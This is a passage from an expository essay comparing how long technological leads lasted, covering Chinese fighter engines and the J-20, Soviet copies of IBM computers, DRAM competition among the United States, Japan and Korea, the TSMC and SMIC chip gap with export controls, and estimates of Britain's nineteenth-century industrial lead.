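| WS-15 (fighter) | China | 1990s | unclear in December 2026 |
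| JT9D (airliner) | United States | 1965 | 1970, in the Boeing 747 |
| RB211 (airliner) | Britain | late 1960s | 1972, in the Lockheed TriStar |
| CJ-1000A (airliner) | China | about 2010 | still in testing in 2025 |

China's WS-10 entered service about 34 years after the F100 and 25 years after the AL-31F, and for some time it was unreliable. China had been assembling the Russian Su-27 fighter under licence, and in 2004 it broke the agreement so that it could build its own version, the J-11. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian aircraft. The paper also reports that China spent some $22 billion on a combat engine between 2010 and 2015, so money was not the main obstacle.

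The WS-15 is meant for China's first stealth fighter, the J-20. It should let the aircraft supercruise, which means flying faster than sound for long periods without an afterburner, a device that adds thrust by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. A WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and an anonymous source said in 2018 that engineers still had not found the main cause of the engine's problems. Because of these problems, the J-20 entered service in 2017 with a weaker domestic engine. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

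China has since fitted fighters with its own engines. Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, dates the public debut of a J-20 with domestic engines to 2021. The J-15T, a carrier-based fighter, now has Chinese engines in place of Russian ones, according to Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026). The earlier J-15 had so little power that it could take off from a carrier only with half its fuel or half its missiles.

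The WS-15 has been slower to appear. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that a prototype flew with two WS-15s in 2023, but the J-20As from an operational brigade that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick thinks the WS-15 may have problems or need more work, or that the air force may find the latest WS-10 good enough. That version's reported maximum thrust of 32,000 to 35,000 pounds is close to that of the American F119, while the WS-15's designers aimed for 40,000. Maximum thrust is a poor guide to how long an engine lasts or how well it performs without an afterburner. A Chinese commentator said on state television that domestic engines already allow supersonic cruise, but no published test data support this.

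Liang reported on 8 December that another new engine, the Tianshan, was already flying in Chinese fighters (*China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*, 2026). It has single-crystal turbine blades. The report comes from state media and relies partly on the manufacturer, and officials have not confirmed which fighter uses the engine.

Outside estimates also show a gap that has narrowed but not closed. In *Buy, Build, or Steal* (2011), Saunders and Wiseman put China about two decades behind the most advanced air forces in developing and producing fighters. In *A red banner year for the PLA*, a Lowy Institute review of 2025, the defence analyst Sam Roggeveen calls China a leader in military technology but still places it behind the West and Russia in aircraft engines. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon, in its annual report of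 December 2025, expects further progress on engines to be gradual.

China is further behind in large turbofans. The engines that make airliners economical send most of their air around the core. China's first domestic engine of this kind appeared in public on a military transport in September 2025, 55 years after the Boeing 747 entered service with such engines. The C919, China's rival to the Boeing 737, uses engines from a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025) gives a reason for the delay. Since the 1970s, Western makers of military engines have relied increasingly on suppliers that the airline business sustains, and China has hardly any civil engine industry.

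### Why imitation may have become slower

Andrea and Mauro Gilli offer a general explanation for China's difficulties. They qualify an assumption often made by scholars of international relations, that a latecomer has an advantage because it can copy what others paid to invent. The Gillis argue that this holds only if the follower can build up the necessary skills and factories cheaply and the leader's knowledge spreads easily. They think both conditions were common before the First World War and have become rare as weapons have grown more complex.

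A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between parts grows faster than the number of parts. Among n parts there are

n(n − 1) / 2

different pairs, which gives about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of those pairs never affect each other, and good design keeps them apart, so the formula exaggerates the difficulty. But it shows why putting an aircraft together can be harder than making its parts. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

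The skills and tools needed to copy a technology have also become more specialised. Early carmakers could use those of bicycle and sewing-machine factories, and in the First World War Rolls-Royce was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Such transfers are now much harder. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft much easier to detect by radar. When Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union then illegally bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, so a lack of tools may delay a follower for less time than a lack of experience. Chip-making has similar obstacles.

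The Gillis consider tacit knowledge the more lasting barrier. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so no defector could bring more than a fraction of the project's knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a secret nuclear-warhead material codenamed Fogbank, few records remained and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

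### The Dreadnought and the F-22

The Gillis test their theory on two rising powers. In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose steam turbines and uniform battery of big guns made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany seemed poorly placed to respond, because it had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of serious experience in building its own. German officials had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed larger ships because their cost threatened his support at home. German shipyards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905.

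Germany nevertheless commissioned its first dreadnought in October 1909, less than three years after Britain. The ship still had piston engines, but by 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. The Gillis estimated that catching up took three to five years in all. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells hit their targets, against 2.3 percent of German ones. But Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships there, and Germany had 16. Britain therefore lost its monopoly on dreadnoughts in 1909 but kept its naval superiority through the war.

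China had far more outside help in trying to match the American F-22 with its J-20. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and combined stealth, supercruise and software that merges data from many sensors. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also examined the F-117 shot down over Serbia, and Russian experts trained its engineers to build the Su-27. China began the J-20 in the late 1990s, and it entered service twelve years after the F-22. The Gillis judge that the J-20's sides and rear are easier to detect than the F-22's, and that its canards (small forward wings) make it more visible from the front. They also infer that its sensor software lags, but their evidence is weak because it comes mainly from reports of trouble with simpler flight-control software.

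Copying saved China little time, since the J-20 and the F-22 each took about twenty years to develop. It may have saved somewhat more money than the 14 to 20 percent the Gillis estimate, because the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. They also cite a US Air Force study which estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped in 2011, would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying another 194 aircraft. That figure shows that blueprints alone are not enough to resume production, though part of the money would pay for tools and suppliers rather than for recovering lost know-how.

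Even with better data on the J-20, the comparison would be flawed because the two followers had very different starting points. The Gillis treat both as having started with low absorptive capacity, but Germany in 1906 was already building modern battleships and had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies. China in the late 1990s could produce only fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China would have needed longer than Germany to catch up even if weapons had not become more complex.

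Jet engines allow a fairer comparison, because the product is the same in both periods. The Soviet Union copied the Nene within a few years, while China needed decades to develop a dependable WS-10, even with Russian engines to study. That supports the Gillis' argument, though British companies had shown Soviet engineers around their factories. Japan's experience helps to separate the effects of complexity from those of poverty. Japan was rich and technically advanced in the 1980s and 1990s and worked closely with the United States, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

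### Critics, and Chinese aircraft since 2019

The Gillis had named Michael Horowitz among the scholars who think particular military technologies are not difficult to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *International Security*, which had published the article, and the Gillis replied in the same exchange, *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues 2019).

The political scientist Robert Farley argued that China may be behind the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answer that second place may be worth little when stealth aircraft and radar compete directly, because a small flaw can reveal an aircraft and sensors keep improving. Their answer is strongest for a fight against the United States. A second-best stealth fighter could still be a large advantage against Taiwan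 or India.

Other political scientists told the Gillis that a determined enough government will find a way. The Gillis replied that some production skills take years of practice however much a country wants them, and the WS-15 is a good example. Gady asked whether China could instead use cheap missiles against expensive American ships and aircraft. Mauro Gilli accepted that such weapons often cost much less than their targets, but noted that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggests that it did not consider missiles sufficient. This does not fully answer the objection, because the American lead in stealth, which Brow dates at nearly twenty years, was ended by defences against stealth aircraft rather than by copies of them. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) cites an analyst who considers Chinese anti-stealth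 sensors limited or unproven individually but formidable as a combined system.

In 2019, the Gillis predicted that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", but said it might catch up eventually. Their prediction has largely held for jet engines. At the end of 2026, 21 years after the F119 entered service, China had not clearly fielded an equivalent across its J-20 fleet.

Their forecast looks weaker for whole aircraft. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed land-based and carrier versions of a second stealth fighter, the J-35. That month the Mitchell Institute, a think tank close to the US Air Force, estimated that China was building 120 J-20s a year. At that rate, China would need only 20 months to build as many J-20s as the total number of F-22s the United States bought. The institute had a reason to stress the threat because it was arguing for more American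 fighters, but even half that rate would be large. If numbers can make up for some of the J-20's weaknesses, China may be able to offset much of the American advantage without matching the F-22.

In December 2024 China also began flying two new tailless aircraft, the J-36 and J-50, which many analysts regard as the generation after the F-22. The Pentagon expects such fighters to enter service by 2035 (Air Data News). Neither is simply a copy of an American aircraft in service, so both are consistent with the theory that copying is slow. The theory implies that China gained its design experience through decades of its own work. The Strategist supports this, crediting the many programmes on which Chinese engineers have trained since the 1990s. The J-36 was still in testing in September 2026, when *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026)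 described further changes to its design. It has three engines, an unusual number for a combat jet (Erickson, 2024). It may need the third because of its size, or because China lacks an engine powerful enough for two to suffice.

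## Case histories of computers and chips

A fighter engine can stay useful for decades, but since the 1960s the number of transistors on a leading chip has doubled about every two years. A country that copies a computer will therefore finish long after the leader has replaced it. Some leads in computing still disappeared within a few years, but the American lead over the Soviet Union was longer in the 1980s than in the 1950s.

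### Britain's early start

By early 1944 Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, was using an electronic machine called Colossus to work on German messages. The US Army unveiled its own electronic computer, ENIAC, two years later. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so British companies gained little from it.

Britain openly led the United States in computers that store their programs in rewritable memory, as almost all computers now do. The first ran at Manchester in June 1948, and Cambridge had one in regular use from 1949. The first American one to enter full service, in Washington, followed in May 1950, so Britain led by between one and two years.

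Britain's early lead in computers did not carry over into sales. The British company Ferranti delivered its first commercial computer in February 1951, weeks before the US Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC. Ferranti sold about nine machines of that type, while the makers of UNIVAC built 46. IBM delivered nearly 2,000 of its model 650, starting in 1954. British engineers could still match the best American designs. Their Atlas of 1962 was among the most powerful computers in the world, but they built only a handful.

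American companies had a larger home market and a much richer military customer. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how US Navy and Air Force air-defence projects brought together laboratories, universities and manufacturers in the 1950s. IBM, Honeywell and Control Data then adapted the results for business customers.

### Soviet computers before the copying began

The first Soviet electronic computer ran in Kyiv in 1950, a little over two years after the Manchester machine. Its designer, Sergei Lebedev, finished a larger one in Moscow in 1952, then the fastest in Europe. In May 1950 the science editor of a Soviet literary newspaper published a scornful attack on American enthusiasm for computers, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). Meanwhile, the Soviet military was developing computers in secret.

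The Soviet Union first fell behind the United States in manufacturing computers. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet factories began producing computers in series in 1955, at least three years after American factories did. From 1955 to 1969 they made about 5,200 computers, compared with about 90,000 in the United States. In 1970 they made about 800, compared with 16,000 in the United States.

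CIA analysts thought the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good", but production, components and service were weaker. Workers assembled machines largely by hand in batches of about 20, and two computers of the same model sometimes differed so much that they could not run the same program. Memories were small, and magnetic tape was poor. Factories earned rewards for meeting output targets and had little reason to help customers. Buyers therefore often had to install and repair the machines themselves, and each repair could make a computer a little less standard.

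### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union decided to build a compatible family, which it called Ryad ("series"). Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project reluctantly because most had computer plans of their own.

The date of the decision is uncertain. Holland notes in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* (1974) that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked it about ten years earlier, while the official history placed it in December 1969. Bodrova and Kalinov's *How IBM Won* (2025) uses declassified archives to show that in 1967 the Soviet leadership accepted that its earlier measures had failed and the gap was still growing. It blames rivalry between departments and a failure to see how much computers mattered, and notes that the government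 ignored other options from leading scientists.

Copying IBM's computers spared the Soviet bloc much of the cost of design and gave it access to the world's largest collection of programs. But the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) found the Ryad project at least three years late. Soviet planners had apparently counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. The Soviet Union had probably obtained embargoed IBM machines to examine, which would have helped engineers build a prototype but did not help factories mass-produce it. One mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, five times the price of its IBM counterpart.

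### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The table lists estimates from the 1971 study and three later CIA reports: *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) and *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which records the views of a conference of outside experts.

| Period | What the analysts compared | Soviet lag (years) |
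|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Start of series production | at least 3 |
| 1970s | First deliveries of Ryads and their IBM models | 7 to 8 |
| 1984 | Mainframes, allowing also for quantity, quality and cost | 11 to 12 |
| 1984 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3 to 5 |
| 1984 | High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |
| 1986 | Information technology as a whole | 5 to 10 or more |
| Late 1980s (forecast made in 1980) | Mainframes in use | about 15 |

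The Soviet lag in mainframes more than doubled between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Whether it kept growing depends on the measure. The lag in first deliveries held steady, since the second Ryad family followed its IBM model by about as long as the first had. The analysts thought the lag was longer for ordinary users, because priority customers received machines first. A 1983 estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall, but up to 15 years behind in some important areas of computing.

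These estimates came from a rival and were based partly on catalogues, brochures and emigrants' accounts, but Soviet officials were no more optimistic. Leese recounts that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told a former American official in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms "for a generation or two", because modern weapons depended on computers. According to Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences conceded that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only keep the lag from growing.

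### Why copying did not close the gap

If a follower takes C years to copy a machine and delivers a new copy every T years, it is C years behind when a copy arrives and C + T years behind just before the next one. IBM delivered the System/360 in 1965 and the Soviet bloc delivered the first Ryads, which copied it, in 1972, so C was about 7. The second Ryad family began to arrive in 1977, so T was about 5, and the lag swung between about 7 and 12 years. If performance for a given price doubles every two years, a 7-year lag means the follower's machines offer about 1/11 of the leader's performance at the same price, and a 12-year lag means they offer 1/64. The actual swings were smaller because the Soviet bloc also delivered interim Ryad models.

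To catch up by copying, the Soviet Union would have had to copy each generation in less time than the one before, but its engineers found each generation harder to copy. By 1987 the CIA's conference had concluded that dense chips were so difficult to reverse-engineer that a crash programme to acquire and copy them was of limited value. The bloc also had to keep following IBM's architecture if it wanted to keep using IBM's programs.

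Low output made the problem worse. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their progress to volume, because a manufacturer that makes millions of chips soon learns which production steps ruin them, and Soviet manufacturers had far fewer failures to learn from.

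Buying a foreign factory could achieve little by itself, as one in Yerevan, now the capital of Armenia, shows. A Japanese company built it to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetic coatings on fine wires, and supplied enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicates. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, more than the company's own plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity, because Soviet metals were not good enough. The Japanese company handed over the plant in December 1976 and stopped making plated-wire memory the same year.

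Some Soviet scientists wanted to develop native designs instead. That might have preserved more skill, and Leese argues that the Soviets wound down most of their independent work because the West seemed willing to sell. But the gap was already growing before 1967, and the main weakness was in manufacturing rather than design. A native computer would have needed the same integrated circuits, disks and tape that delayed the Ryads.

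### Export controls in the Cold War

The United States and its allies restricted sales to the communist bloc through CoCom, a committee of NATO members and Japan with a list of more than 500 embargoed items. In 1971 the CIA judged that these rules and separate American controls had so far kept the Soviets from getting the technology to produce modern computers. It expected that even if the Soviets could buy this technology, by 1975 they would be making only a copy of a computer that the United States had mastered in 1964.

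In 1973 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had acquired much Western machinery for making integrated circuits despite export controls. The next year, during détente, the Nixon administration let companies sell the Soviet Union more powerful computers without special licences, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil in return. Critics replied that inspectors could control how the Soviets used a machine but not what they learned from it. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by J. Fred Bucy persuaded the government to focus export controls on know-how instead of finished goods. The panel considered reverse engineering ineffective and worried more that Soviet engineers would learn to design and build advanced equipment by operating it.

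The controls blocked some important purchases. Time reported that the US government had stopped the sale of an advanced computer worth $13 million, and in November 1985 the CIA called CoCom a major obstacle to Soviet hopes of buying a complete computer factory. The controls probably lengthened the lead, but nobody can say by how many years, since no similar Soviet industry was free of them. The Yerevan plant suggests that free trade alone would not have closed the gap. The causes the CIA listed in 1985 were mostly domestic: rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and managers with no incentive to take risks.

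### Memory chips, from America to Japan to Korea

Around 1970, Japan did not look far ahead of the Soviet Union in computing. The CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities*, a survey from about that time, counted 4,575 computers in Japan and estimated 5,000 to 6,000 in the Soviet Union. Apart from IBM's subsidiary, Japan had six computer manufacturers, and five of them relied on designs licensed from American companies. But Japan was already better at components than any other non-communist country except the United States, and it supplied advanced parts to American computer makers.

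Japan challenged the United States in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Intel, an American company, launched the first commercially successful DRAM in 1970. In 1976 the Japanese government brought five companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, into a four-year research programme on very dense chips. The programme cost about 70 billion yen, and the government paid roughly 40 percent. Researchers from the companies worked in a joint laboratory on common problems such as lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon, but each company designed its own chips and competed to sell them.

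Approximate shares of world DRAM sales show how quickly the lead changed hands:

| Year | American companies | Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 70% | under 30% |
| 1982 | about half | about half |
| 1986 | 20% | over 75% |

The American lead lasted about twelve years from Intel's first success, but only six from the start of the joint programme. The programme only partly explains Japan's success. Japanese companies had already won about 40 percent of the market for 16-kilobit chips by the time the programme ended in 1980. They also had better quality control and banks that were willing to wait for returns. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large American buyer, announced that memory chips from even its best American supplier failed more than four times as often as those from its Japanese suppliers. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985.

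In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that set minimum prices for its chips. The high prices helped new competitors, especially in South Korea. Samsung entered the business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, when it was about four years behind the leaders. It invested heavily even when prices collapsed, had nearly caught up by the end of the decade and became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. South Korea as a whole overtook Japan in about 1998, ending a Japanese lead of some sixteen years. American companies had mostly given up on memory, but they regained first place in the chip industry as a whole in 1993 with microprocessors and other products that were harder to replace.

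### TSMC and SMIC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) now has the most advanced factories for logic chips, which do calculations. China's most advanced manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Companies label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), though the labels no longer match any dimension on the chip. The dates below are approximate.

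| Generation | TSMC volume production | SMIC production | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 for simple chips, 2023 for phone processors | 3 to 5 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, if its N+3 process counts | 5 or more |
| 3 nm | 2022 | none yet | at least 4 |

SMIC's N+3 process is hard to rank against rival processes. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone whose Kirin 9030 processor was made with N+3. Some of the chip's wires were closer together than those on chips made with Intel's 18A process. But N+3 packs in far fewer transistors than 18A, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). Its density is comparable to that of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process from 2020, and its chips are slower and less efficient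 than those from modern processes. SMIC was therefore about five years behind TSMC in density, and by late 2025 TSMC had begun producing 2 nm chips.

Comparing finished products gives a different figure for the lag. Lee (2026) reports in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the research company SemiAnalysis judged the Kirin 9030 Pro about equal to the chip in a three-year-old Android flagship. Good design can make up for part of the lag in manufacturing. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, goes further in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), arguing that performance matters more than labels and putting Chinese logic chips at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels.

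### Why extreme-ultraviolet lithography matters

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit. The smallest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

smallest line = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k cannot fall below 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm and reach an NA of 1.35, which gives about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 10 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China.

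SMIC gets below the DUV limit by multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can misalign the pattern. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that this has brought China close to the 5 nm class, but with larger chips, more defects and slower production. The experts he cites doubt that going further would make economic sense. Another approach is to package several chips together. According to the German company Zeiss, cited by Kuo (2026) in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*, this improves performance but cannot fully replace EUV. Zeiss has an interest in making that claim because it makes the optics for ASML's machines.

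China is also trying to build EUV machines. A prototype in Shenzhen was reportedly producing EUV light by late 2025 but had not yet made working chips. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares the Chinese effort to where ASML stood fifteen years before chipmakers first used EUV in mass production. China may need less time, because it knows the method works and has reportedly hired former ASML engineers. It would still need suppliers of mirrors and light sources good enough to run in a factory day and night.

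### Export controls since 2022

The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in October 2022 it extended controls to advanced chips, design software and manufacturing equipment for China as a whole. Japan and the Netherlands later added their own restrictions.

The argument that controls lengthen the lead rests mainly on EUV. SMIC was four years behind at 28 nm and 14 nm and has been about five years behind since, with no 3 nm process in sight. It also lacks production capacity, which limits the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than their design.

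Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese tools. A factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to help a local supplier fix an inferior one. Once foreign supply becomes unreliable, the local supplier gains customers, money and practice. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, attributes China's near-frenzied expansion of chip production mainly to a wish to control processes whose suppliers have become hard to reach.

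Neither side can show what would have happened without controls. A one-year increase in the lag is small, and it might have occurred anyway because each generation is harder to make. China had already adopted its plan for high-technology industry in 2015, so some of the expansion would have come without American pressure. Both views may be right over different periods, since controls can keep China behind while it lacks EUV machines and still leave it with a stronger industry if it builds its own. The Soviet Union offers little guidance because its factories lacked China's volume, competing companies and foreign customers.

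### Why the same industry produced opposite results

Japan and the Soviet Union both began with American designs, but Japanese companies could also buy the latest American tools, and they sold their chips to the same demanding customers as their American rivals. DRAM suited them because it is a standard product. A computer maker could replace an American memory chip with a cheaper or more reliable Japanese one without rewriting any programs, so Japanese companies soon won sales through better manufacturing. Those sales paid for the next factory and gave engineers more failures to learn from. Soviet factories had captive buyers, so they lost few sales because of poor quality and learned little from it.

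Rapid technical progress widened the difference between them. Memory makers moved to a new generation about every three years, which made much of the leader's equipment obsolete and gave a well-prepared rival a new chance to compete on equal terms. Samsung later used the same opportunity against Japan. A follower that took seven years to make each copy missed two generations each time.

Mazarr (2026) argues in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* that China does best in mature, widely available technologies that a skilled second mover can improve and produce at scale. DRAM fitted that description in the 1980s, but leading-edge logic chips do not, because one company controls the supply of a machine needed to make them. China has the customers, engineers and output that Japan had then, but it cannot buy the tools to make leading-edge chips.

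## Output statistics for Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in the nineteenth century covered cotton, iron, steam power, shipping and banking, so historians measure it with estimates of output rather than by the date of a single achievement, such as a country's first jet engine or its first chip of a given type. The lead ended before 1840, in the mid-1960s or at one of several dates in between, depending on what they count and which rival they choose.

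### How historians estimate output before national accounts existed

Governments began publishing regular national accounts only in the 1930s and 1940s. For earlier years, historians estimate a country's output industry by industry. They take quantities such as tons of coal from tax, trade and company records, and numbers of workers from censuses. They then weight each industry by its size and correct for price changes.

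Comparing two countries also requires a purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both. In *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (2004), Broadberry and Irwin calculated one for 1850 from the prices of just five goods: wheat, raw cotton, cotton cloth, raw wool and coal. At their rate of $5.53 to the pound, the average American worker produced £51.60 a year, 4 percent less than the British worker's £53.90. At the official rate of about $4.86, the same American output would have been worth £58.70, 9 percent more than the British worker's.

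For their main estimates, Broadberry and Irwin start from 1910, when both countries had recent censuses of production, and work backwards. American output per worker was 125 percent of the British level in 1910. That ratio had risen by about a third since 1840, which puts the 1840 figure at 94 percent. If they overstated relative American growth by only 0.1 percentage points a year over those 70 years, the true figure for 1840 is about 101 percent and Britain had no lead.

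Even the figures for 1910 are uncertain. *Changing Economic Leadership* (Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, 2013) puts British income per person that year at 77 percent of the American level. Broadberry and Irwin's methods give 89 or 95 percent. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known long-run estimates, arrived at 93 percent by projecting back from 1990 prices, when people bought many things that did not exist in 1910. If income grows at 2 percent a year, Britain was 13 years behind at 77 percent and less than 3 years behind at 95 percent.

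Much of the disagreement concerns American farms and mines. Frankema and colleagues estimated that an American farm worker produced $488 of output a year, compared with $347 in Broadberry's earlier work. They also counted oil and gas in mining, while Broadberry and Irwin compared mining productivity using only coal and iron ore.

### Manufacturing, total output and income per person

In 1982, the economic historian Paul Bairoch published the standard estimates of world manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives the shares for 1860 to 1900. Britain here means the United Kingdom, including Ireland.

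| Year | Britain (% of world manufacturing) | United States (%) | Germany (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 14.8 |

Other estimates differ somewhat. A table on Fordham University's website puts Germany's share of world industrial production in 1913 at 17.7 percent and Britain's at 14.0 percent.

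Maddison's figures for total output and output per person, rounded and in dollars at 1990 prices, show a different pattern:

| Year | Total output, billions: Britain | United States | Germany | Output per person: Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 36 | 13 | 27 | 1,710 | 1,260 | 1,080 |
| 1870 | 100 | 98 | 72 | 3,190 | 2,440 | 1,840 |
| 1913 | 225 | 517 | 237 | 4,920 | 5,300 | 3,650 |

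In 1870 Britain made more than a fifth of the world's manufactured goods but only about 9 percent of total world output. On these figures, Britain never had the world's largest economy. China's was still almost twice as large in 1870, because China had more than ten times as many people.

### When rivals overtook Britain

The next table shows how long Britain's lead lasted by each measure. Dates that fall between years with estimates are approximate.

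| Measure | Britain took the lead | Britain lost it | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, among the main industrialising countries of the West | About 1820, from France | Early 1870s, to the United States | About 50 |
| Share of world manufacturing | About 1860, from China | Early 1890s, to the United States | About 30 |
| Manufacturing per person | By 1800 | About 1910, to the United States | At least 110 |
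| Income per person, Maddison | About 1850, from the Netherlands | Soon after 1900, to the United States | About 50 |
| Income per person, Frankema and colleagues | Late 1700s, from the Netherlands | About 1880, when the United States drew level | About 100 |
| Output per worker, against the United States | By 1840 | About 1890 | At least 50 |
| Output per worker in manufacturing, against the United States | No lead in 1840 or later | Before 1840, if it ever led | Unknown |
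| Output per worker, against Germany | By 1871 | Mid-1960s | At least 90 |

In Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, which Macmillan reproduces, Britain stood at 100 in 1900 and the United States at 69. By 1913 the United States had reached 126 and Britain 115. Germany passed Britain in both total manufacturing and total output shortly before the First World War.

Some economists date the American lead in income much earlier. Marianne Ward and John Devereux put the United States ahead in 1872, and Leandro Prados de la Escosura by 1820. Broadberry and Irwin object that only 32 percent of Americans were in the labour force in 1870, compared with 45 percent of British people. Equal incomes per person would have required the average American worker to produce 37 percent more than the average British worker, and they see no evidence of such a gap. Frankema and colleagues' higher farm and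 mining figures narrow the disagreement but still give Britain a small lead in 1870.

American manufacturing workers already produced 2.4 times as much as British ones in 1840, and they produced about twice as much in 1910. Britain stayed ahead in overall output per worker because a far smaller share of its people worked on farms, where output per worker was low. In about 1850, 60 percent of American workers were in agriculture, compared with 28 percent of British ones. If American workers had been distributed across sectors as British workers were, with output per worker in each sector unchanged, the average American worker would have produced about 24 percent more than the average British worker.

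The United States overtook Britain mainly by moving people off farms and improving its services. In transport and utilities, American output per worker rose from 88 percent of the British level in 1870 to 191 percent in 1910. Railways, telegraphs and telephones handled large volumes at low cost, and American companies applied the same approach to other services. The approach suited banking less well, and Britain was still ahead in finance and other private services in 1910.

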